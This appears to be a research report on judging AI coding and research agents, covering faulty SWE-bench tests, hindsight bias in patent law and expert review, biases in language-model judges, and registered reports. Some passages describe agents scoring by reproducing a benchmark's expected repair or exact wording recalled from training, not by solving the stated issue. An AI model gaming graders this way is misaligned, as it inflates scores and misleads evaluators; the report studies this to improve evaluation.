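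The agent receives the issue and the code from before the repair, but not the tests. Its changes, called a *patch*, must pass the tests that failed before the repair. They must also pass the *regression tests*, a median of 51 per task, which check that the patch hasn't broken anything that already worked. Jimenez and colleagues say that an agent's solution may differ from the original, but their filter checks only that the original repair passes, not that a different correct one would.

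In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair. This subset, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability.

### Narrow tests, unstated features and weak tests

A test is too narrow if it requires a detail that the issue doesn't specify. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user complained that Pylint's program diagrams ignored type hints. For the code `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The original developer fixed this by adding a function called `get_annotation`, which a test file imports by name.

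The issue never mentions the name `get_annotation`, which the test file imports. Suppose an agent puts the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`, and the diagrams are correct. Python still stops with an import error when it loads the test file, so the tests in that file never run and the agent fails the task.

Other tests check for features that the issue doesn't mention. A function in the mathematics library SymPy finds the values of *x* for which *x*^*n* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that it missed the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The developer's pull request fixed this along with two other issues, and the tests cover all three. The agent sees only the issue about *x* = 0, so it can fix that issue correctly and still fail the tests.

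Tests can also be too weak and accept wrong repairs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a fault in the charting library seaborn, which mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to points. The test removes *x* and *y* from the same rows, so a patch that handles those rows but fails when only *x* is missing would pass.

### Why 59.4% is not the rate for the whole set

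In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in at least 82 of the problems (59.4%). The tests were too narrow in 49 of these and required unstated features in 26, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI's summary describes all 82 as having tests that reject correct solutions, but the breakdown clearly supports this only for the 75 with narrow tests or unstated features.

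The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems in OpenAI's sample, which were ones that agents often failed. Tests that reject correct repairs make agents fail, so such a sample will contain an unusually large share of them. If the other 362 problems had no faults, the rate for the whole set would be 82/500, or 16%. The true rate is probably higher, because an agent can pass a faulty test by happening to make the same choices as the original developer. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) also argues that OpenAI's sample shows how grading goes wrong, but that measuring how often would require a representative sample.

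*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) examined all 500 problems. Two language models read each issue and its tests, without the original repair, and judged whether every reasonable correct repair would pass. For 117 problems (23%), both judged that some would fail. On problems whose status was already known, this method caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, although most of these problems were clear cases.

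Their results also show how much OpenAI's choice of sample matters. The models flagged 85% of the problems that none of the top 30 publicly submitted agents solved, and 5% of those that at least 90% of the agents solved.

To check whether the models were just flagging hard problems, Aggarwal and Hu compared problems that engineers had expected to take about the same time to fix.

| Estimated time to fix | Problems | Flagged | Average solve rate, flagged | Average solve rate, not flagged |
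|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 261 | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over an hour | 45 | 58% | 16% | 68% |

Harder problems were flagged more often, but difficulty alone can't explain gaps of more than 50 percentage points within each row.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen the tests on flagged problems and reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests but hadn't broken a regression test. Of these, 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Only 29% of the failed patches on those problems passed. The difference suggests that the original tests had rejected many valid repairs, but passing a looser test doesn't prove that a patch is correct.

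Under the standard requested in another Pylint issue, Pylint should store its data in `~/.local/share/`, but the test requires a different folder, meant for temporary copies. None of the top 30 agents passed this test. All 30 patches passed a looser test, including one that used the location named in the issue. But the looser test would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue justifies.

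### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose issues come with human-written requirements. OpenAI withdrew this advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had checked all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while engineers, five per task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

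Unlike the 59.4%, this estimate is for the whole public set, but it leaves out any faults the filter missed. It also includes faults other than rejecting valid repairs. For 9.4% of all tasks, more engineers chose weak tests as the main fault than any other fault. That leaves about 25% with strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions.

Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of the same 731 tasks for overly strict tests alone. But they had no set of Pro tasks known to be sound, so they couldn't measure how often their method wrongly flags a sound task.

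*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 tasks (66%). Its team overlaps with the original benchmark's, so this check is less independent. The main problem was the grading scripts or software environment in 247 of the 480 tasks, and unstated requirements in 141, or 19% of the full set. The estimates of how many tasks have overly strict tests differ by nearly a factor of two, partly because Dan and colleagues count each task under only one fault.

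### Wrong repairs that pass

Narrow tests lower scores by rejecting valid repairs, but weak tests can also raise them by accepting wrong ones. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these patches (19.8%), and the best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. An earlier study, cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

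Stronger tests can also be too narrow. In one problem, Django, a framework for building websites, has to pass a database password to another program. The original repair converts the password to text first. The old test used only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The new test includes other types, so those patches fail. Yu and colleagues call them wrong, which is fair if Django allows a numeric password. But their summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so someone could also argue that the new test requires an unstated feature. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Yu and colleagues found new tests tied to the original repair in 53 of the 500 problems and revised or removed them before the main evaluation.

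### What a failed test says about strategy

As defined earlier, *A* contains the strategies in a solver's valid outputs. If an evaluator counts only patches that pass the tests, *A* will leave out strategies found only in valid repairs that the tests reject, and the solver will appear unable to use them.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found many such cases in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built much like SWE-bench. Language models looked for tests that might reject correct repairs, then wrote an alternative repair and ran the tests on it. By this method, 55% of 2,001 tasks had a faulty test. In a sample of 512 tasks, the figure was 74% for tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts and 20% for those it sometimes solved.

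On one task, 30 of 40 attempts did what the issue asked but failed the tests. The only attempt that passed did more than the issue asked. On another task, the model failed all eight attempts, but passed seven of eight after Zhang and colleagues added a sentence stating what the test required. Unlike Hou and Tang's cues, such additions were meant to state a missing requirement without giving away the solution. The first eight failures were therefore poor evidence that the model couldn't repair the fault.

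The opposite error is to overrate a solver that has learned to match the expected repair. Suppose a fault has four valid repairs, *a* to *d*, and the tests accept only *a*. A varied solver that uses each repair a quarter of the time scores 25%, while a repetitive one that always uses *a* scores 100%. Because the passing patches all use *a*, PCMD calculated from them is 0 for both solvers and misses the difference in variety. Calculated from all valid patches, PCMD is 0.75 for the varied solver and 0 for the repetitive one.

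An agent can learn the expected repair from its training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

Training on narrow tests can also reward this kind of matching. One SWE-Gym task requires a warning about an outdated feature without specifying the wording, but its test accepts only the original developer's exact text. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the original sentence, and four others failed only because of their wording. Training then makes the model more likely to write the original sentence. ModeBench showed that variety can fall even when all correct answers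 earn the same reward, and in this task correct answers earn different rewards. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether their trained models used fewer approaches.

### The case for keeping the tests

Tests from old pull requests already exist, take few resources to run and apply the same standard to every agent. A test can also reasonably require a specific name, since other code in the project may depend on it. Zhang and colleagues accept that a test for exact wording can be useful to the project, but consider it unfair to grade someone on wording they were never given.

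Protecting existing behavior is a strong reason to keep the regression tests, but a weaker reason to keep the narrow ones. On the problems Aggarwal and Hu flagged, 90% of the failed patches broke no regression test. These patches are a good place to look for valid strategies that the benchmark recorded as failures, so an evaluator could keep all the regression tests and have someone check the patches against the issue.

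Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that narrow tests can also distort comparisons between agents, even though every agent faces the same tests. If every patch that passed the looser tests were valid, each of the top 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 problems, and 28 of them would change rank. These gains are upper limits, but the agents' original totals differed by only 43 problems, so even smaller gains could change the order.

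### Loosening the test or completing the instructions

Dan and colleagues refused to loosen tests because, they argued, this changes what the benchmark measures, so they added the missing requirement to the instructions. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or repair, then had to pass the hidden tests with a solution written from the new instructions. In one task, an agent had to list the applications on a Mac. When it couldn't read an application's name, it was supposed to use the folder's name, which was `Sample.app`, but the test required `Sample`. None of the agents tested had solved this task. After Dan and colleagues added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending, all five systems they reran solved it.

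This change makes the grade fairer, but it does so by ruling out `Sample.app`, a solution that met the original stated requirements. That is worthwhile when measuring whether agents can follow complete instructions. A looser test is better for studying how many different repairs they find, if someone also checks that it still rejects wrong ones.

Auditing the tasks can also improve training. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, some with completed instructions. Over three runs each, the model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Replacing only the tasks the model never solved gave no consistent gain. This left in place the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved, which affected training most.

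OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch. This avoids tying the tests to an old pull request, but new tests can still be weak. *Veritas* (2026) examined 106 tasks with hand-written checks from the DeepSWE benchmark. In 36 of them, the reference repair still received full marks after one part of it was deleted.

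## Patents and research agents: expert judgement after the fact

Unlike a list of known solutions, a developer who reads a patch can accept a good repair that the tests reject, and can sometimes suggest a simpler one that nobody had written down. But the developer judges after seeing the patch, and often the original repair too, and people who know an answer tend to overestimate how easy it was to find. Patent courts face this problem whenever they ask whether an invention was obvious, and so do researchers who grade AI agents' work on questions the researchers have already answered.

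### Knowing how the war ended

Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as fact. Each group read a different outcome, so three of them were told something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the information in the passage.

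| Outcome of the war | Estimate without a reported outcome | Estimate by the group that read this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four different events. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated likelihood in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts seemed important. The passage about the British and the Gurkhas mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one run, students rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 out of 7 if they believed the British had won, and at 4.1 if they believed the Gurkhas had won.

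In a second experiment, every student read an outcome but had to answer as if they didn't know it. The average shift was still 9.2 points, which was not reliably smaller than before. In a third, students had to guess the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome, and the shift was 8.7 points. This task is the closest to judging what another solver should have seen. The chess experts who had seen both mates made a similar mistake when they overestimated how many players would find the shorter one.

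The instruction to ignore the outcome failed more on some passages than on others. Fischhoff found an average shift of only about one point for the war, compared with 8 to 14 points for the other three events, a difference he attributes to chance.

Later attempts to repeat the second experiment also had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful one from 2021 with 890 participants and an average shift of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and an exploratory analysis put the effect at 0.12 standard deviations. FORRT lists another failed replication from 2024. Both unsuccessful studies also examined symptoms of depression, and they may not be fully independent. The bias may therefore be much smaller in some settings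 than Fischhoff's averages suggest.

### Hindsight, outcomes and new evidence

Suppose a delivery agent has to choose between a coast road, where vans arrive on time on 95% of days, and an inland road, where they arrive on time on 80% of days. The agent picks the coast road, and a landslide blocks it. A judge who says that anyone could have predicted the landslide is showing hindsight bias. Another judge may accept that nobody could have predicted it but still call the choice a bad one because the parcel arrived late. This is *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result.

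Suppose instead that a judge learns after the event that the road authority had published a landslide warning that morning. This is still a fair reason to criticise the agent, because the agent could have read the warning at the time.

People can also learn from outcomes. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four almost identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. After hearing of another Gurkha victory, the judge can reasonably raise the estimated chance of a Gurkha win above 50%, since they have now won three of five. Learning and bias can occur together. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study in which people misremembered their earlier estimates as closer to the truth than they were, while their estimates for new objects improved.

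A critic who says that an agent missed a better strategy is claiming both that a better strategy existed and that the agent should have found it. Later discoveries can support the first claim, because a better strategy found a year later was available all along. The second claim depends on what the agent knew and how much searching it would have taken to find the strategy. Both are hard to estimate for someone who already knows the answer.

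### Would a skilled person have found it obvious?

Patent law turns the second claim into a legal test. To get a patent in the United States, an invention must be new, and it must not have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Until 2013 the test was what was obvious when the inventor made the invention, and for later applications it is what was obvious just before filing. Lunney and Johnson (2012) explain in *Not So Obvious after All* that the nonobviousness requirement is meant to reserve patents for substantial advances and deny them to trivial ones. But judges and jurors must decide what was obvious at that earlier time after reading a full description of the invention.

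*Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) reports the first experimental test of hindsight bias in patent decisions. According to Lunney and Johnson, one group of law students read about a problem and the existing technology, then judged whether a solution would have been obvious. A second group read the same material plus a short description of an inventor's solution. A much larger share of the second group said a solution would have been obvious.

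Mandel also tested jury instructions that named the bias and warned against it, but they didn't reduce its effect. This agrees with Fischhoff's original finding that people couldn't set an outcome aside when told to. Evidence about the invention's later success didn't correct the bias either. Mandel concludes that courts may often apply the obviousness requirement too strictly and so reject inventions that deserve patents.

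The gap between the two groups shows that knowing the solution changes people's verdicts, but not which verdict is closer to the truth. When Fischhoff asked people what they would have said without knowing the outcome, the group that didn't know it provided the right comparison. But the standard in patent law is whether a solution would be obvious to a skilled person, and law students who can't think of it may wrongly assume that an engineer couldn't either. The students without the solution may have underestimated how obvious it was, while the others overestimated it.

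In a related objection, Lunney and Johnson argue that the important question is whether looking at the invention makes the verdict more or less accurate. They also consider "hindsight" the wrong word, because an inventor's work leads up to the invention. That objection to the word is fair, but a juror can still overestimate how easy a solution was to find, whatever the date of the document that revealed it.

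A direct test would be to give the problem and the existing technology to engineers who hadn't seen the invention, and count how many arrived at it. This is usually impractical in a patent case, which may concern a problem that engineers solved years ago. The test is much easier with AI systems, because an evaluator can give the same task to fresh solvers of similar ability and see how often they find the strategy.

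### Requiring a written reason

Many inventions combine existing parts, and such combinations often look obvious once someone has made them. To guard against this, the Federal Circuit, the court that has heard American patent appeals since 1982, required evidence of a reason to combine the parts. Suppose an inventor mounts a known electronic sensor on a known type of adjustable car pedal. Someone challenging the patent might cite an earlier article that recommended putting such sensors on pedals. The article is useful evidence because its author hadn't seen the invention.

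Courts also consider what other people did. If several competent teams tried to solve the problem and failed, the solution probably wasn't obvious, and their failure can't be a product of hindsight. Commercial success, copying by competitors and widespread licensing also count, but they are less direct evidence, since a product may sell well because of its price or advertising. Lunney and Johnson point out that these facts arise after the invention, so a court may forbid hindsight and then immediately require evidence from after the event.

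The main objection to requiring a documented reason is that it can protect trivial inventions. Engineers seldom publish articles recommending a step that any colleague would take without being told, so the most obvious combinations may have the least written evidence. Lunney and Johnson believe that fear of hindsight is one reason the obviousness requirement became so weak. They report how often obviousness was the reason patent holders lost infringement suits.

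| Period | Share of losses due to obviousness |
|---|---|
| 1940s to 1982 | about 65% |
| 1984 to 2001 | under 15% on average |
| 2005 | under 5% |
| After the 2007 ruling in *KSR v. Teleflex* | nearly 20% |

In *KSR*, which concerned an adjustable pedal with a sensor, the Supreme Court rejected the Federal Circuit's rigid use of its rule and found the invention obvious. The figures fit Lunney and Johnson's account, but they are shares of losses, so they also depend on how often patent holders lost for other reasons and on which disputes reached the courts. They don't show how many trivial inventions received patents. Mandel reports that the rule didn't appear to remove the bias, so it may not have solved the original problem either.

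An evaluator of AI systems faces the same choice. If they call a strategy missed only when something in the task's materials pointed to it, they will rarely blame a solver unfairly, but they will overlook strategies so obvious that nobody wrote them down. If they rely on an expert's sense of what was obvious, they will catch more of these omissions but blame more solvers unfairly. Some lawyers have proposed splitting patent trials so that jurors consider the problem and the existing technology before they learn of the invention. An evaluator can do something similar by listing the strategies before reading any outputs.

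### Agents given unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had experts grade AI agents on questions that the experts had spent months answering. They chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. An agent received the main question of one paper and had to write its own paper on it. The original authors, who knew the subject far better than a typical reviewer, then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

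The first question was whether researchers could split a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behavior, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The second concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm to warn users when new data made such a model less accurate, using a distinctive property of these models.

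Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. They had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors set the questions without suggesting how to answer them.

The first agent trained versions of a model to be more formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical, then studied how the resulting weight changes related to one another. The second tried several signals from inside the TabPFN model and found that none beat simpler methods. It concluded that no such signal would work, and recommended an alarm that used only the model's predictions.

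David Africa gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject"), and Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 ("Strong Reject"). Both authors were confident in their verdicts and found the papers hard to follow, but they were impressed that the agents had reviewed the literature and run large experiments with no technical help except a repair to the agent software.

### Which criticisms depend on knowing another route

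The reviewers already had their own solutions, so their verdicts could have been unfair in the way patent lawyers fear. The reviews are published in full, so readers can check each criticism. The table gives a judgement on whether each one would still stand if the reviewer had never worked on the question.

| Criticism | Paper | Does it stand without the reviewer's own solution? |
|---|---|---|
| A few failed signals can't prove that no signal works | TabPFN | Yes, the inference is wrong |
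| The recommended alarm largely repeats published methods | TabPFN | Yes, for anyone who knows those methods |
| There are too few tests on real changes in data | TabPFN | Yes |
| The paper gives no good reason for choosing its five traits | Persona | Yes |
| The paper measures a trait by counting typical words, after training on text full of such words | Persona | Yes |
| The paper doesn't create a space that researchers can search for new personas | Persona | No |

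Almost all of the case against the two papers therefore rests on flaws in the work. The TabPFN paper also fails a stated requirement, because its alarm uses only a model's predictions and so doesn't depend on anything special about TabPFN. The alarm also performed worse on real changes than on artificial ones, scoring 0.60 compared with 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In the last criticism in the table, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which was partly to create such a space. The agent's instructions asked for a way to change behavior through the weights, evidence on whether the traits were independent, and a test of their effect on some other behavior. They didn't ask for a space to search, so missing that idea isn't a failure to meet the task's requirements. Africa seems to have recognised this, since he marked the remark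 as a side comment that he wouldn't put in a review.

He said that the paper needed a principled reason for its choice of traits and gave OCEAN, a standard model of five personality traits, as an example. This advice is partly a criticism of the work and partly a suggestion of another route. An arbitrary choice of traits is a flaw, but it doesn't follow that OCEAN is the strategy the agent should have found.

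Reviews by other AI systems offer some independent support. Each agent could send its paper to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished document and a review form. These reviewers had not seen the original authors' solutions but raised many of the same objections, including the hand-picked traits and the leap from a handful of failed signals to a general conclusion. They never recommended acceptance, but this is weak evidence of good judgement because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well.

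The AI reviewers mostly chose "Weak Reject", a milder verdict than the human reviewers gave. The human reviewers may have understood the flaws better, but they also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A better test of the reviewers' fairness would be to have other specialists, who hadn't seen either solution, grade the agents' papers and the originals without knowing who wrote which.

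Nguyen's private knowledge sometimes helped the agent. He confirmed from his own experience that the signals it had tried don't work, which made its narrower finding more credible. But the same knowledge could make a finding seem less valuable, since someone who has spent months learning that an approach doesn't work may not be surprised to read it.

### Options in the agents' own plans

The agents' logs provide evidence of missed alternatives that doesn't depend on what the reviewers knew. The persona agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. After encouraging early results with the first, it dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within its first 14 hours and didn't change direction again, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both agents finished with over half their money for model calls unspent.

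These options came from the agents' own lists or experiments, so nobody had to supply them later. The logs contain no evidence that any of the abandoned approaches would have succeeded with more work. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a human researcher might have changed course sooner and more effectively. That judgement is post hoc, and nobody gave human researchers the same question and six days for a direct comparison.

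They also ran the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. This agent made no novel contribution either, but it used data that had changed in the real world, while the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. The second run gives better evidence than a reviewer's opinion would that an agent could find and use more realistic data for this question, though a single run by a different model doesn't show how likely the first agent was to do so.

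Before the experiments, 12 collaborators recorded their predictions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and seven expected a lack of creativity or judgement to be the main cause of any failure. Most expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. Because of this record, the team can't claim afterwards that the agents' engineering skill was predictable, but the predictions don't show which research strategies a good agent should have found.

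### Hindsight in language-model judges

Many evaluators now use language models as judges, so it matters whether models have the same bias. Jhang (2026) tested this in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, using 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. A model first estimated the probability of an outcome. In a separate conversation, it read that the outcome had happened, then estimated the probability it would have given from the situation alone.

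When Jhang told the models to set the outcome aside, their average estimates were slightly lower than the original predictions in four set-ups, which used GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two settings. Without that instruction, Claude's estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher than with it, and Gemini's were 0.9 points higher at its higher setting. These shifts are small compared with those Fischhoff found in people.

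The result is encouraging but narrow, because estimating the probability of an everyday event is quite different from grading another system's work. The situations come from a public dataset, so the models may have seen them in training. The study also doesn't show why the estimates fell; the models may have overcorrected when told to ignore the outcome. By contrast, according to Jhang, a 2026 study of clinical timelines found that giving models the outcome shifted their judgements in a way consistent with hindsight bias.

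Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, studied grading directly, but for a different bias. *Anchoring* is the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. Eight models scored 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. In one condition, the prompt also described the answer as a revision and gave the attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that earlier score at random from below 4, so it contained no information about the answer.

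The added details reliably lowered the average score for seven of the eight models. The score fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and their acceptance rates fell by 22 and 14 percentage points. The effect was close to zero for two of the Llama models. A warning to ignore the details didn't reduce the overall effect, although the researchers tried this with only one model on one scoring task. In a separate test on a company's classification data, a wrong earlier label changed about 10% of judgements that would otherwise have been correct.

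The scoring experiment has over 185,000 usable responses, but all of them concern the same 20 answers. It also can't isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the prompt added the attempt number at the same time. It still gives a practical reason to hide earlier verdicts from a judge, but it is only indirect evidence about hindsight, since a random score doesn't reveal a solution.

In neither study did judges see a better strategy and then decide whether the solver should have found it. An evaluator could test for hindsight bias in this judgement with the delivery task from the start of the report, where *b* is a longer route that avoids the tolls. All the judges would see the road map, and half would also see *b*, which costs £40. Each judge would then estimate how many of 100 agents would find a route that costs £40 or less, and the evaluator would run 100 agents to see how many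 did. Suppose 20 did. If the judges who saw only the map estimated 25 and those who also saw *b* estimated 60, the second figure would be a clear case of hindsight bias. Unlike Mandel's experiment, this one would also show which group's estimate was more accurate.

### What an expert can recognise

Experts can recognize the value of a result that is not on any list. In one experiment, the persona agent trained a model to adopt the style of a badly behaved model. The model adopted the style without the harmful behavior that earlier research might have suggested. Africa called this a significant finding and knew of no public paper that had reported it. The agent would have received no credit for it if its work had been judged by comparison with the results of his own paper.

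He also judged how much it mattered. He thought the result was significant only because it went against expectations, and it didn't change his verdict on the paper. An unranked reference set doesn't show how much each item matters.

The AI reviewers had the same difficulty with flaws. They found many of the serious ones but listed them among numerous minor complaints. The agents treated all the complaints as about equally important and responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The human reviewers, however, singled out the choice of data and experiments as the main reason to reject the papers.

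## Registered studies: fixing the list of strategies before seeing outputs

An evaluator can guard against hindsight by fixing and dating the reference set of strategies before reading any outputs. This *frozen list* prevents the evaluator from later adding a strategy because the agent failed to use it, or redrawing the categories so that two of the agent's outputs count as one. Either change could alter the verdict.

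Suppose the task is to prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. An evaluator lists five strategies.

| Strategy | How the proof works |
|---|---|
| *a*, induction | Going from *n* to *n* + 1 adds 2*n* + 1, and *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)² |
| *b*, pairing | The first and last numbers average *n*, as do the second and second-last, and so on, so the total is *n* × *n* |
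| *c*, picture | 2*k* − 1 dots form an L around a square of side *k* − 1 and make a square of side *k* |
| *d*, cancelling | Each odd number is *k*² − (*k* − 1)², and in the sum everything except *n*² cancels |
| *e*, subtraction | The numbers from 1 to 2*n* add up to *n*(2*n* + 1) and the even ones to *n*(*n* + 1), which leaves *n*² |

An agent is asked for as many proofs as it can find. It uses *b*, *c* and *d*, which are three of the five strategies (60%). After reading its answers, the evaluator remembers another proof, which doubles the sum of 1 to *n* and subtracts *n*. Adding it lowers the score to three of six (50%). The evaluator then decides that *c* and *d* are one strategy, because both depend on the fact that *k*² − (*k* − 1)² = 2*k* − 1. The score is now two of five (40%).

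An evaluator who wanted to favor the agent could use the same fact to merge *a* with *d* on the original list. The agent would no longer have missed induction, and its score would be three of four (75%). All these changes are mathematically defensible, but a reader who sees only the final list can't tell whether the evaluator would have made them for a different set of answers.

### Registered reports in psychology

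Researchers who test hypotheses can similarly look at the data first and then present their findings as predictions, or try several analyses until one supports the hypothesis. Journals add to the problem by preferring positive results.

For a *registered report*, researchers submit their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan to a journal before doing the study (Henderson and Chambers, 2022, *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report*). If reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the article whatever the results. A second review then checks whether the researchers followed the plan and reported any departures from it. More than 300 journals offered the format by 2022.

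Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. They consider it plausible that less bias in the registered reports explains part of the gap.

There are other possible reasons. Researchers may choose the format when they doubt a hypothesis, for example to repeat a finding they distrust, and such hypotheses will fail more often however honestly people report them. A short calculation shows how far this explanation can go. If *π* is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, *w* is the chance that a study detects a true effect (its power) and *α* is the chance of a false positive, unbiased studies will find support at a rate of

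*π* × *w* + (1 − *π*) × *α*.

With *α* at the usual 5% and *w* at 90%, a rate of 44% means that about 46% of the hypotheses were true, which is believable. A rate of 96% would require both *π* and *w* to be about 96% or higher, but psychology studies commonly have low power, as van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) note in *Preregistration in practice*. The choice of hypotheses could therefore explain much of the 44% rate, but it could hardly explain the 96% rate.

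The 96% may be partly due to how support was counted. According to van den Akker and colleagues, Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as support, which the formula doesn't allow for. Scheel and colleagues also found the ordinary papers by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis", without matching them to the registered reports by topic. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports to two ordinary papers and again found less support for hypotheses in the registered reports. This makes a difference in topic a less likely explanation, though O'Mahony considers the cause unproven.

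Lower quality in the registered reports is also an unlikely explanation. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers. The ordinary papers didn't score higher on any of 19 criteria.

Parapsychology, the study of claims such as telepathy, is a useful test of registration because most scientists expect its hypotheses to be false. *Registered reports* examines a parapsychology journal that was an early adopter of the format. In the registered reports, 11 of 131 tests (8.4%) were significant, compared with 66 of 232 (28.4%) in the other papers. If every hypothesis were false, about 5% of tests would be significant by chance, and 8.4% is statistically compatible with that.

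Posting a plan in advance, without the journal's review or promise to publish, may do much less. Van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 studies that had such *preregistrations* with 193 related studies that didn't, and the share of positive results was almost the same (69% and 68%). However, they counted only results that matched a planned hypothesis in the first group and nearly all results in the second. Still, preregistration leaves a journal free to reject a study with negative results. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* adds that departures from the plan may be harder to spot than in a registered report.

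The comparison suggests that a dated list of strategies may achieve little if nobody checks the final results against it. The evaluator should also promise to report every task, because someone could keep the list unchanged and publish only the tasks on which the agent missed the most strategies.

### Two AI studies with different procedures

Hou and Tang recorded their analysis plan and predicted answers under version control, which keeps a history of changes to files, before each confirmatory run. They were comparing eight search rules, so they could otherwise easily have found one that fitted the answers afterwards. Their first method of selecting new puzzles gave only 13 with four solutions, so they changed the method before any model had answered and eventually used 24.

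Another problem appeared only after the first ZebraLogic runs. The program that extracted the models' final answers had rejected many complete answers because of their spelling or layout. The share of valid answers from Qwen seemed to fall by 63 to 76 percentage points when the prompt specified a random search order. With a better extraction program, that share changed by less than four percentage points.

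Hou and Tang published the results from both programs. The new one changed five planned tests from unsuccessful to successful, but they didn't call these confirmations, because they had chosen the program after inspecting the responses. They then reran the main conditions with that program fixed in advance. Publishing both sets of results let them correct an obvious measurement error without hiding how they had chosen the new program.

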